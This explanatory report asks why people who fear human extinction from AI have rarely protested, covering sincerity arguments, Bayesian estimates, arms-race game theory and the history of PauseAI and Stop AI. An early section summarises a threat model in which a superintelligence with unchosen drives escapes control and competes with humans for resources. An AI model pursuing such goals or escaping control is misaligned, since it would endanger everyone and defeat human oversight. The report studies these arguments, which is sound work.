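# Why people who fear human extinction from AI have not marched on Washington, and how they answer the question

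## What the challenge says and what it assumes

For more than twenty years a small circle of researchers has written about the risk that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction. Some of them, and a larger number of people who came to the subject later, now ask governments to slow, pause or ban AI development. In this report, advocates are people who publicly argue both that AI could cause human extinction and that its development should slow or stop. Listeners often challenge them by saying that anyone who believed AI may kill everyone would be protesting, so people who do not protest either do not believe it or are not serious. This challenge mixes up whether advocates mean what they say, whether they are right, and whether marching would help, and the answer to any one of these questions can be yes while the other two are no.

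### The advocates and their claim

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is the oldest organisation among the advocates. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it and Nate Soares is its president. MIRI has studied advanced AI for over two decades and now holds that humanity's best chance of survival is an urgent international pause on frontier development (work towards models more capable than today's best). In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

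PauseAI, a campaign group with local chapters, was for some years almost the only group organising street protests on the subject. It wants a treaty that bans superhuman AI until people can build it safely. Stop the AI Race, a newer protest group active in San Francisco, asks the companies to commit to stop building more powerful models if every other major developer verifiably does the same. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) wrote that he joined the group's July march because its demand was so exact, and that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general.

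These groups fear superintelligence, AI that is better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. In The Great Simplification's *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (2025), a podcast interview, Soares stressed that these tasks include developing technology and building better AIs. He added that no existing system is superintelligent yet, but that many AI companies openly say they aim to build one that is.

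In a Carnegie Endowment podcast for a foreign-policy audience, Bateman and Soares (2025), *Will AI Kill Us All?*, he gave his case for expecting such a system to kill people. Engineers grow modern AIs rather than write them line by line. They understand the process that tunes the numbers inside the machine but not the result, so the machine can end up with drives that nobody chose. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a superintelligence with its own goal would compete with people for them, much as builders destroy an ants' nest without ill will. Engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to escape or take control, but the methods must work the first time on a system that could, because there would be no second try.

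The claim is conditional, and the challenge is hard to assess if the condition is left out. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the book's website, states that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and present understanding, everyone on Earth will die. This does not imply that everyone will die. In *Interview with Nate Soares*, an undated conversation with Max Raskin, Soares said that he expects to die from AI, which he called his "top guess", but also that there was plenty of hope, since world leaders could decide to shut the work down. The challenge applies only to people who think the outcome is still open, because somebody who thought doom certain would have no reason to march.

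The challenge also applies to advocates who are less pessimistic than Soares. Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger on these subjects, puts the chance that AI kills everyone below 25% and calls himself a "boring moderate". The researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argue that AI is easy to control and still put the chance of a catastrophic takeover at roughly 1%. Soares told Bateman that a city would close a bridge that had a 25% chance of collapsing, whatever the benefits of keeping it open. If that is right, moderates like Alexander need to explain the absence of a march nearly as much as Soares does.

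### Who puts the challenge, and in what words

The figures for Alexander, Pope and Belrose come from a column in UnHerd, a British opinion site, that is one of the clearest statements of the challenge. It appeared in September 2025, while one man was on hunger strike outside the offices of the AI company Anthropic in San Francisco and another had just given up a similar strike outside Google DeepMind in London. The columnist made some jokes at their expense, but then argued that if the strikers think superintelligence has a high chance of killing everyone, they are not overreacting, and "if anything, they're underreacting". The columnist also saw a non-trivial chance of extinction, and admitted that applause would be more fitting than sneers. Yudkowsky and Soares demand a treaty whose members would bomb the data centres of a country that broke it, and the columnist accepted that this is not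 an overreaction either if one accepts their premise.

The columnist thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are too confident but takes the danger seriously, and complains that people have not acted in proportion to it. The argument does not depend on accusing anyone of lying.

Matt Ball made much the same observation but drew the opposite lesson. On 27 March 2026, after reading forecasters who expect AI to make humans obsolete or kill them within a few years, he published a short post, *No one truly believes in God ... or the Singularity*. He wrote that none of the "AI End-Time Doomers" had "actually changed their lives" and that they were living as they had five, ten or twenty years before. He compared them with Western believers in God. Ball wrote that if he truly expected ecstasy after death, he would yearn for death and would feel joy instead of grief for others who died. Because believers do not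 behave this way, he concluded that they do not really believe.

Ball's factual claim is too sweeping. Soares, who used to work at Google, dates his alarm to Thanksgiving Day 2012, and by 2025 he had spent more than ten years at MIRI. By ordinary standards, he changed his life, though one might still call the change a comfortable one.

The version of the question that mentions Washington is harder to attribute to anyone. It appears as a paraphrase in a comment on *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*, a post in which the designer of MIRI's march page invited readers of the forum LessWrong to sign a pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 people did so. The commenter wondered whether the page existed mainly to have something to say when people ask, "if you think everyone will die, why aren't you organizing a march on Washington?", but named no one who had asked. The comment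 is fair evidence that people in the field are familiar with the question, but it doesn't show who asks it or how often.

Some people put the challenge more harshly and ask why believers are not bombing data centres. The blogger Sean Goedecke reported this version in September 2026 in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*. Yudkowsky answers in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that calling for a law differs from calling for individual violence.

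Interviewers have tended to ask Soares a gentler question. In September 2025, Jon Bateman asked him what it is like to hold such a belief, and whether it is frightening or lonely. "I don't let it cause me to lose too much sleep," Soares replied, and said he had mourned in 2012, when he first saw the problem. In an October 2025 episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host asked whether he feels fear from day to day that AI will kill him and everyone he loves. He said he expects this to happen, that he is not always afraid, and that "you just got to live well".

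The same host asked Soares twice what worried listeners should do. He told them to call their elected representatives, talk openly about the danger, and push back whenever somebody calls superintelligence inevitable. He did not mention a march. He had recommended calls because some officials had told him privately that they were worried, and he thought hearing from voters would make it easier for them to say so in public. A sceptic could take his calm and his modest advice as signs that he does not hold the belief strongly. But he was choosing what he thought would work, and he may have chosen badly without being insincere.

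### Three versions of the challenge

The UnHerd column and Ball's post both start from the gap between what people who fear extinction from AI say and what they do, but they reach different conclusions. It helps to name each possible conclusion separately.

- The sincerity version: you do not really believe that AI may kill everyone.
- The truth version: it is not true that AI may kill everyone.
- The advice version: you should be out protesting.

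Ball's post is almost purely the sincerity version of the challenge. Other critics move from that version to the truth version, usually without noticing. They reason that if even the people who make the claim do not act on it, the claim cannot have much merit.

The warning could be true even if the people giving it were insincere. Whether a superintelligence would kill people depends on facts about machines, not on how Soares spends his time. Sincere people are often wrong, and a cynic can repeat a true warning for money. Sincerity bears on whether the warning is true only when it gives a listener reason to trust someone's testimony. Suppose a listener has no view of her own on AI and takes the danger seriously only because well-informed people seem to fear it. If she finds out that they do not, she loses her reason for concern but gains no reason to think AI safe. A listener who has examined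 the argument itself, including whether engineers know what goals they are training into a system and whether tests on weak systems carry over to strong ones, loses very little.

Whether people who warn of extinction are sincere is a separate question from whether they are right, and writers on the subject hold most of the possible combinations of views on the two. Goedecke is sure that they are sincere but doubts their claim, and he admits that the idea still strikes him as too silly to believe. The UnHerd columnist takes the danger seriously and finds the response too small. A critic in the Human Progress newsletter grants that many advocates are sincere but holds that this excuses nothing, since sincere people have often worked for destructive policies.

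The advice version comes mostly from the advocates' own side. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* explains the methods of Stop AI, which has blockaded OpenAI's offices and is separate from Stop the AI Race. The post complains that too many people who think everyone could die soon are "standing on the sidelines", and asks them to act. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on a forum for the effective altruism movement, makes the same complaint about the pledge to march on Washington. Only a little over 1,000 people had signed it when the essay's author last looked, which is fewer than the number who work in AI safety. The essay urges those who have not yet signed to do so.

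The advice version of the challenge assumes that advocates are sincere, since there would be no point in telling a liar to act on his beliefs. It usually also assumes that their beliefs are true, which leaves a question of tactics. An advocate can therefore agree that she should have been marching for years without conceding anything about her sincerity.

### The premises of the sincerity version

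Written out in full, the sincerity version has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A person who believes that AI may kill everyone does what would lower the risk.
2. Marching would lower the risk.
3. You are not marching.
4. So you do not believe that AI may kill everyone.

The argument is close to valid, but people act on what they think will work, so the premise about marching has to concern the speaker's opinion of whether a march would help. A speaker who wrongly thinks a march would be useless will stay at home even if she believes everything she has said. To infer insincerity from her absence, the challenger has to know that she expects marching to help. Most versions of the challenge skip this step because it seems obvious to the challenger that a frightened person would march.

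Many advocates do not find it obvious that a march would help, and the most common answer to the challenge is to deny that it would. According to the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, large marches can be powerful, but marches "can send the wrong message if they're small". The page's designer wrote that it is not obvious that small protests do anything. Others prefer an insider strategy, in which they try to lower the risk through technical research, work inside AI companies and private talks with officials, without public pressure. Goedecke describes a common argument for this strategy, which is that somebody is going to build superintelligence and the first system may be able to stop all the others, so careful people had better get there first. Many advocates think this reasoning is disastrous, but a person who accepts it has a sincere reason not to march.

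Believing that a march would lower the risk is also different from believing that your own marching would. Someone may be convinced that 100,000 people in Washington would change policy, but also that her own presence at a gathering of forty would change nothing. This is a collective action problem, in which many people would gain from acting together but each has little reason to act alone.

Another kind of answer disputes the premise that believers act. If this means that a believer does everything that would lower the risk, then no one has ever believed in a serious danger, since people who feared nuclear war in 1983 also went to work and took holidays. If it means only that she does something, then writing a book, changing career or telephoning a senator is enough, and her absence from a march doesn't show that she lacks the belief. The challenge is persuasive only if it means that a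 believer must act in proportion to the danger, and people disagree about what that requires. Soares's remarks about mourning and then living well belong with this answer, because he denies that belief has to show itself as constant alarm.

Ball's comparison with religion can also be used against the premise. He observes that people who profess a belief in heaven do not long for death, and infers that they do not believe in heaven. His observation could equally mean that people routinely fail to act on beliefs they do hold, out of habit, attachment or unwillingness to look odd. In that case the advocates would be much like everyone else, which is unflattering but does not imply that they are lying about their beliefs.

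Some advocates can answer that they do march. PauseAI's Washington chapter organised a march from the Capitol along the National Mall to the State Department, according to its event page, PauseAI DC's *DC March for an AI Treaty*. The page shows seven people as having gone, though this is its own tally and not a head count. In March 2026 Stop the AI Race rallied outside Anthropic's office, an event that Transformer covered in *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The sincerity version of the challenge fails against people who were at these events, so a critic has to say instead that they did too little, as the UnHerd columnist said of the hunger strikers. That is a different complaint, and a critic can make it against any protester by naming something more drastic that she has not done.

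### How much staying at home proves

An argument that fails as a proof can still be decent evidence. Perhaps staying at home does not show that a speaker is insincere but makes it more likely. How much more likely is a matter of arithmetic, and the tool for it is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information. With S for "the speaker is sincere" and H for "the speaker stays at home", the rule is:

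P(S given H) = P(H given S) × P(S) ÷ [P(H given S) × P(S) + P(H given not S) × P(not S)]

If a listener starts out 60% confident that any one speaker is sincere, then of 1,000 people who say that AI may kill everyone, the listener would expect 600 to be sincere and 400 to be insincere. Suppose 99% of the insincere ones, or 396 people, stay at home because a march would take a day and they have no fear to act on.

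Now suppose that 90% of the sincere speakers, or 540 people, also stay at home because they think marches are useless, live far away, or feel awkward holding a sign. A speaker who stayed at home is then one of 936 people, of whom 540 are sincere. Learning that a speaker stayed at home should therefore hardly change the listener's confidence, which becomes 540 ÷ 936, or about 58%.

Suppose instead that only 30% of sincere people stay at home. Then 180 sincere speakers are at home alongside the same 396 insincere ones, and the listener's confidence that the speaker is sincere drops to 180 ÷ 576, or about 31%, even though the speaker's behaviour is the same.

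| Sincere speakers who stay at home | Confidence in a speaker who stays at home | Confidence in a speaker who marches |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58% | 94% |
| 60% | 48% | 98% |
| 30% | 31% | 99% |
| 5% | 7% | 99% |

The middle column changes only because the assumption in the left-hand column changes. The challenge is as strong as the assumption that people who sincerely fear extinction would march, and anyone who finds the challenge overwhelming has usually assumed this without arguing for it.

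To get a better figure, one could take a group whose sincerity nobody doubts, such as people who fear a war or a polluted water supply and have nothing to gain from saying so, and count how many of them ever attend a demonstration. The figure cannot come from the advocates themselves, because a defender will take the many who have not marched as proof that sincere people mostly stay at home, a critic will take them as proof of insincerity, and both will have assumed the answer. Individual cases at least show that someone can hold the belief without being enthusiastic about marching. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* is by someone who expects everyone to die if the companies succeed, wants them to stop making their models smarter, and still has "mixed feelings" about a march that PauseAI helped to organise.

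The right-hand column shows a quite different pattern from the middle one. A speaker who marches gains a great deal of credibility under every assumption in the table, because so few insincere people would march. Marching is a costly signal, an act that supports a claim about the actor because it demands more than an insincere person would give. Advocates who want to be believed therefore have a reason to march, even if staying at home is only weak evidence against them. Experiments would be needed to show whether real audiences respond this way.

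The 99% is an assumption too. If a tenth of the insincere speakers would march for attention or funding, and a tenth of the sincere ones would march out of fear, then neither marching nor staying at home is evidence of sincerity or insincerity, and the listener stays at 60% either way. The critic on the Human Progress newsletter raised this issue by asking what the movement would do differently if its main motives were status, funding and influence. That is the right question, but if the answer is "nothing", the movement's behaviour supports neither the cynic nor the believer.

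A listener could also start higher than 60%. Goedecke's main evidence for sincerity, which doesn't involve protest, is that Yudkowsky was publishing papers about the danger by 2008, when almost everyone still saw the subject as science fiction and there was no AI company's share price to inflate. Someone who gives that record weight might start at 90%, and would still end at about 73% even on the harsh assumption that only 30% of sincere people stay at home.

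A related challenge concerns money instead of marches. The economists Tyler Cowen and Bryan Caplan, among others, have told people who predict extinction to bet or trade on it, and a simpler version is to ask why they still save for retirement. The usual reply is that nobody could collect on a bet on extinction because everyone would be dead. Soares told Raskin that he would take some bets "if there was a way to bet on it". Caplan and Yudkowsky partly solved the problem by having Caplan pay in advance. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity is still here in 2030. But doubling over thirteen years is a real interest rate of only about 5.5% a year. Yudkowsky has in effect taken out a small loan that lapses if the world ends, and someone who did not fear AI might accept it for the cash. Retirement savings are also weak evidence of what someone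 believes. A person who thinks there is a 70% chance that everyone dies still sees a 30% chance of growing old, and will want the money then.

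## Up to 2024, why most advocates did not take to the streets

The first public protests about catastrophic risks from AI took place in 2023. Until then, the people who feared such a catastrophe spent their time writing papers, raising money and trying to convince other researchers. Many of them were not yet advocates in the full sense, because they did not ask anyone to slow AI development. That was the obvious demand for a march, but it was unpopular among the people who were most afraid.

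### Researchers and donors before crowds

The early field treated extinction as a technical problem. Nobody knew how to give a superintelligence goals that people could live with, and the field's founders hoped to solve this problem, called alignment, before anyone built one. Transformer describes their belief that a few very clever people with enough money and computing power could save the world without anyone's help or permission. Donors could help by paying for good mathematicians, but a crowd of protesters had nothing to contribute to that work.

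They also thought publicity was dangerous, because a politician or investor who heard that a superintelligence could overpower every rival might want to own the first one. The worry was reasonable, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* warned a wide public of the danger but also helped inspire OpenAI.

The insider strategy grew out of these views. The first step is to persuade talented researchers that the danger is real, and the second is to find donors to pay them to work on alignment, so that it advances faster than "capabilities", the field's word for what AI systems can do. Some of the researchers take jobs at the leading companies, so that their methods will be in use wherever the first dangerous system appears. Others get to know officials, who may one day write rules. Nearly every step depends on the goodwill of people who build or admire AI.

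AI researchers were hard to win over. In *Facing AI extinction*, an April 2023 article for New Scientist, the AI researcher David Krueger recalled that by 2012 several rounds of disappointed hype had led most of his colleagues to stop asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction. Anyone trying to change that opinion had good reason to avoid being seen at a protest.

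### The 2022 argument over slowing down

In his August 2022 essay *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022), Scott Alexander asked readers to imagine that Exxon, Shell and Greenpeace belonged to one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties, and that Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He wrote that AI safety worked like this because two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest companies advancing AI.

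Alexander could see why some people thought building AI and making it safe might go together, as building aeroplanes goes together with preventing crashes. But many people in AI safety believed that a misaligned AI could end the world, that nobody yet knew how to align one, and that delay was the best hope. On that view, helping to advance AI seemed the opposite of what they should do. Perhaps, he suggested, they should copy environmentalists and treat AI companies as opponents. He ruled out anything violent or illegal, and suggested showing mild disapproval of friends who took jobs in capabilities research, or campaigning for regulation. Even clumsy rules might be enough, because European rules on genetically modified crops and American rules on nuclear power had effectively stopped those industries.

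Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, summarised the reasons against campaigning in an essay that December. One was that a campaign would mostly slow the United States and the more careful companies, so reckless people would develop advanced AI first. Preventing that would require worldwide agreement, including from large, frightening countries that are hard to talk to. Another was that campaigning would betray friends inside the companies whose goodwill helped keep safety on the agenda.

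Readers thought Alexander endorsed these reasons. He did not oppose slowing AI, and in March 2023, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 268*, he asked them to stop citing him as an authority against it. He had written the essay because every few weeks somebody published a piece asking why nobody was trying to slow AI, everyone agreed with it, and nothing happened. So people in the field were already asking one another a version of the challenger's question before there was any protest to join. If everyone did agree, it is fair to ask why they did nothing more.

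Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, gave the fullest answer to the case against. Her best-known argument concerns the arms race. She imagined two players who each choose whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. She then changed the game so that building destroys everything, either always or half the time. These are the payoffs to one player:

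| Game | Neither builds | Only you build | Only your rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arms race | 0 | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| Building always destroys everything | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| Building destroys everything half the time | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

In an ordinary arms race, you do better by building, whether or not your rival builds. If building always destroys everything, you do better by not building, whether or not your rival builds, so having a rival gives you no reason to race. In the last game, you do better by doing what your rival does, so two players who trust each other can both stop.

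Grace's numbers imply that building alone is worthwhile if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and that building in response to a rival is worthwhile if it is below 90%. She warned that the numbers are made up and that extinction is more than ten times as bad as the cost of the research. If the loss from extinction is 100 units instead of ten, building alone is worthwhile only below about 8%. The 90% threshold stays the same, because in this game holding back does not reduce the danger once a rival builds.

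The game therefore partly supports each side. Someone who puts the risk at 20% should strongly prefer that nobody build, but should still build if she is sure that her rival will. So she can work at an AI company and sincerely fear what it makes. The same reasoning favours a conditional pause, because she would not build if she were assured that her rival wouldn't either.

Grace also built a spreadsheet in which players divide their effort between speed and safety. In one example, AI has only a 7% chance of dooming everyone, the rival puts everything into speed, and full investment in safety cuts your chance of finishing first from 50% to zero. Half of your safety work also benefits the rival. Under these assumptions, it is better to put everything into safety than to race, because bringing the rival halfway to a safe system is worth more than the lost chance of winning. Most people would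 expect the opposite. Grace claimed only that the model shows it is not obvious whether to race.

She answered the claim that restraint is hopeless by listing valuable technologies that people have held back. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Scientists hardly pursue human cloning anywhere, even though there is no treaty among all the countries that could gain from it. She thought even a year or two of delay would be worthwhile, because safety research would continue, politics might change, and public opinion can move fast, as it did in February 2020.

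She seems to have been most annoyed by the double standard of people who would happily try to design a perfectly good god-like machine but said that talking to foreign governments was too ambitious. She wrote that if Yudkowsky had taken that attitude to technical work, he would have noticed the obstacles in 2005 and given up.

Grace mainly asked people to think about slowing AI, and only tentatively guessed that they should do it. She listed about ten ways to do it, including television appearances, science fiction, public reproof and "other activistic means", but no march. *The case for slowing down AI*, which made a similar argument to general readers, described the idea as practically taboo within the tech industry. The field still needed persuading to discuss a slowdown, so it was some way from demonstrating for one.

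### Ten days or so in March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, publicly broke the taboo in March 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and then its stronger model GPT-4. It published an open letter that called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and hundreds of others signed the letter, which also called on governments to impose the pause if the companies did not act quickly.

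Yudkowsky replied in Time within days that a six-month pause was far too short. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide stop to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and states willing to enforce it by bombing a rogue data centre. His view had changed since 2022, when he wrote, in passages that Grace quotes, that the problem was not primarily one of "just getting people to listen". He thought then that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world about a year later.

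Yudkowsky explained part of the change to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the day after the article came out. He had assumed that a ban had no popular support, but his friends kept telling him that people outside the tech industry, when they first heard about the danger from AI, tended to say that perhaps nobody should build it. He found this saner than anything he had heard in twenty years of trying to get the industry to take him seriously, so he decided to say in public what he thought governments should do. Patel asked whether it would be wiser to wait for a more alarming model than to risk crying wolf. Yudkowsky answered that he could not predict what the next model would do, and that by then AI might be so embedded in everything that stopping it would be harder.

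The insider strategy rested partly on the belief that the argument was too strange for ordinary people. If the industry had been the hardest audience all along, the advocates had spent two decades on the people least likely to agree. Grace had suspected as much, having talked about AI risk with taxi drivers, a make-up artist and her therapist without much trouble. But Yudkowsky was relying on what friends had told him, and people who agree with a friend in conversation may not vote on the issue, let alone travel to Washington. He was not hopeful either, telling Patel that he thought everyone was going to die, and that it seemed undignified not even to say what a saner world would do.

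The article reached the White House almost at once. At the daily briefing on 30 March, the Fox News reporter Peter Doocy read out Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone on Earth would die and asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether she agreed that it did not sound good. According to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, she laughed and told him that his delivery was "quite something". The transcript in Mediaite's *Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling About Slaughter* marks laughter from the room as soon as he read the prediction.

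People laughed when a well-known researcher made the advocates' case in a respectable magazine. Anyone who feared looking ridiculous could take the laughter as confirmation, but nobody had marched, and a magazine article is very different from a street protest.

Other people in the field were divided about the article, and the two sides could hardly have agreed on what a protest should demand. One member of the Effective Altruism Forum showed it to four thoughtful friends who did not work on AI. One friend thought it made sense to slow down drastically, while another wanted safeguards but found the article overwrought. A second forum member, who described himself as genuinely frightened of advanced AI, thought that the risk of doom was below 20% and that bombing Chinese data centres would be suicidal.

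### The first protests

Joep Meindertsma, a 31-year-old from Utrecht, put his job on hold to found PauseAI in the spring of 2023. When he first spoke to Meaker (2023) for the WIRED profile *SAFETY FIRST*, he said that he cried every other day and that each goodbye to his parents or friends felt as though it could be the last. He believes AI could cause human extinction, feels that fear constantly, and goes out to protest, though the challenger says no such person exists.

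According to PauseAI's *About Us* page, the group's first public action was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. The group protested there on 23 May 2023 because Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and it asked governments, particularly the European Union, to hold a summit on AI risks and to pause development until they were ready (PauseAI, 2023). A press report from that day described a small but committed group on a street corner.

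PauseAI's own list of protests includes two events before that one, outside Google DeepMind in London from 19 May and outside OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May. The list has 15 entries up to February 2024, two of which were not officially PauseAI's. Six of the protests were in London. Protesters also gathered at the United Nations building in New York, in Melbourne, and in the Netherlands, and they held an international protest on 21 October. The list does not give turnout figures.

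On 1 November PauseAI protested outside Bletchley Park in England, where the British government was holding the first AI Safety Summit. The summit came less than six months after the Brussels protesters had asked governments to meet and discuss the risks. Their lunchtime protest probably deserves little of the credit, since the pause letter and ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject. The protesters had also demanded a pause, which governments did not adopt.

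From May 2023, advocates in London and San Francisco had protests they could join. They could still argue that these were too small to help, which is close to MIRI's view that small marches can send the wrong message.

### Should advocates break the law?

In the months after the pause letter, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum pointed to Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone would die and to the letter's demand, and asked why "we" were not engaging in direct action, including civil disobedience. The suggested tactics, most of which came from the British climate movement, ranged from pickets, walkouts by AI researchers and slow marches to roadblocks, occupations, vandalism and sabotage of computing equipment. The theory came from Martin Luther King, who held that protesters create a tension that forces a community to confront an issue it would rather ignore.

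A second writer on the forum, who knew the climate movement, urged people worried about AI to leave their computers and protest in the streets. Until they did, the writer argued, "the urgency just isn't showing". The writer pointed to a climate walkout by technology workers in 25 cities, after which Amazon promised to reach zero carbon by 2040.

The main reply to the first poster was that a blockade would be a case of the unilateralist's curse. In a group whose members can each take a risky step alone, the most mistaken person can decide for everyone. Suppose that 100 people consider a blockade that would do harm, and each independently has a 2% chance of wrongly judging that it would help. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The replier advised consulting a larger group and listening to its objections before acting.

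By the same arithmetic, a group that waits for everyone to agree can miss a useful protest. If the blockade would help and each of the 100 people has a 2% chance of wrongly objecting, there is an 87% chance that at least one will object and stop it. The unilateralist's curse is a reason to consult people, but a poor reason to let any of them veto a protest, especially a lawful one that would do little damage if it failed.

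The first poster then asked whether the replier would say the same of protests against oil companies. The replier saw three differences. Experts broadly agree that more carbon dioxide is bad, but they do not agree that AI will kill everyone. People had already held many protests against fossil fuels, so one more was unlikely to do serious harm or set the tone for later efforts, as an early protest about AI might. And a badly designed climate policy often still cuts emissions somewhat, while a bad AI policy might not reduce the risk at all. The poster answered that this was an argument for competent policies, and that people could support a moratorium without being sure of extinction. Grace had already disputed the claim about badly designed AI policy, arguing that ignorant regulation slows things down all the time, usually by accident, and that slowing down was the aim.

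Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, argued in 2023 for taking the case to the public by lawful means. She saw public pressure as a complement to the work others were doing inside companies and government. Her proposal was more modest than civil disobedience, so the objections about sabotage and roadblocks do not apply to it. Her opponents had to rely on their worries about access, reputation and polarisation, which they also raised against ordinary pickets.

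Stop AI, by contrast, announced that on 21 October 2024 its members would sit down at the entrance to OpenAI's office, accept arrest, and return after each release until a court held them in custody. At trial they planned to plead necessity, the defence that a person broke the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. Climate activists had used this defence with mixed results. The group thought that if it succeeded, its members might be able to block AI offices and data centres as often as they liked.

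The press release for the sit-in put the probability that advanced AI would cause extinction above 99%. One of the organisers defended that figure for the long run but criticised how a colleague had combined two surveys to estimate that experts put the risk at 14% to 30%. A reader on the forum warned that people would notice only the 99%, which was in bold red, check it, find that only a fringe of experts agreed, and dismiss the group as cranks. Another replied that Extinction Rebellion had grown large in Britain even though climate science gives little support to the idea that warming will wipe out humanity. If that is right, activists can build a movement while exaggerating, though this doesn't justify exaggeration.

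### The reasons for staying at home, and the replies

Grace compared the people she argued with to a friend you invite to the beach. He says he has a parcel coming, it may be windy and his jacket needs washing, and when you solve those problems he mentions dinner. Sometimes such a friend does not want to go, she wrote, but other people just have a habit of looking for reasons why things cannot happen.

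One way to tell the difference is to ask what else each excuse would lead a person to do. We would expect someone who stays home to protect her access to officials to use that access, and someone who thinks small marches are harmful to turn up for a large one.

Advocates who protest may lose their access to companies and officials. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, expected a campaign for regulation to fail and to make AI researchers see the safety community as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Grace replied that the researchers do not want to die either, and that about half of those who had answered surveys were more pessimistic than she was. She also objected to calling a campaign a betrayal, because nobody has a moral right to endanger the world undisturbed. If people fear that companies will punish their critics, she argued, they should say so.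 The access may not have achieved much either. The later essay *What just happened?* blames the insider strategy for helping the three leading companies to push ahead "under the banner of safety". A sincere person can stay at home to keep her access, but if she has had it for ten years and never risked it on an unwelcome request, the challenger may fairly count that against her.

The forum members who opposed picketing OpenAI thought it would make alignment research look crazy and make the public think of killer robots from films. Someone can have this worry and still believe in the danger, and a person who thinks the stakes are enormous has more reason than most to care how the message comes across. Whether protests do cause a backlash has to be judged on evidence from earlier movements. The best reply from 2023 is that the advocates had little dignity left to protect after the White House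 briefing. The worry also applies mainly to small or eccentric protests, so someone who refuses to join even a large, sober march needs another reason.

One reason not to march was the risk of turning the issue partisan. If one party adopts the cause, the other may oppose it out of habit, and an international agreement would have to survive changes of government. The commentator Anton Leicht, in Transformer, makes a related case against building a popular movement. He thinks the field's best assets are its credibility as a body of experts and most people's vague support for regulating AI, and that a badly run movement could lose both. It might also drop extinction from its demands in favour of more popular causes, such as opposition to data centres. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the organised groups that take part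 will shape the law. Keeping a low profile had not won the field the trust of either side. A former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley placed effective altruists just to the right of Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thought they were "the devil". Someone as frightened as Yudkowsky could share Leicht's view, so holding it is not evidence that a person's fear is insincere.

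**Division of labour.** A good mathematician may do more for alignment by doing research than by protesting. Grace gave this reason some support when she complained about loose talk of what "we" should do. She argued that even if campaigning would ruin the safety community's friendships with the companies, many people outside that community had a stake in the outcome and could campaign instead. But a division of labour requires someone to campaign. In 2023 a handful of volunteers were doing so, and specialists who believed in the arrangement could have sent them money or publicly supported them. Many specialists instead argued that nobody should campaign, which may have been a sincere opinion about tactics but was inconsistent with a division of labour.

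**Doubt about the demand.** Many people who feared extinction did not want a pause. Some expected an American pause to hand the lead to China. Some thought safety research would be most useful shortly before dangerous systems arrived, so any slowdown should be saved for then. Others thought technical progress had relieved more suffering than anything else and that stopping AI would throw away its benefits. Grace found several of these arguments plausible and none decisive. Opposing a pause is a complete defence against the charge of insincerity, because nobody should march for a policy she thinks is harmful. Advocates in this report's sense cannot fully use this defence, because they say that development should slow or stop. They can only object to how a demand is worded, as many did to Yudkowsky's mention of airstrikes, and can then be asked which demand they would march for.

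**Low confidence in extinction.** Someone who says that AI "may" kill everyone might mean that the chance is 5%. Grace reported that the typical machine-learning researcher in surveys put it at 5–10%. The usual reply is that a 10% chance of killing eight billion people is, on average, 800 million deaths, and people have marched over much less. But this calculation ignores the downsides of a pause, and someone who puts the risk at 10% can think that the gains from AI are worth some risk and that careful engineering will lower it. An advocate with low confidence can be sincere as long as she is candid about it. If she tells an audience that everyone will die, then gives a 5% estimate when asked why she is not protesting, she was exaggerating to the audience.

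Critics allege that advocates' other reasons for not protesting are cover for career interest. People at AI companies stand to make money from faster progress, and machine-learning researchers enjoy their work, which a pause would interrupt. One critic made the same complaint about Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the field, arguing that its staff had connections with Anthropic and might profit from the company. Personal survival is another possible motive. Grace noted that if safe superintelligence arrived later, future generations would be fine, but people now alive might die just before it could have saved them. In 2025 another writer reported hearing people give this as their reason for wanting AI soon, and was appalled.

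In a survey of 17 AI safety experts about the field's mistakes, reported in Transformer, the former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo said that outsiders would struggle to know how far to trust people's stated motives when those motives tended to produce the same results as deliberately seeking power. Another respondent, Daniel Filan, said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong.

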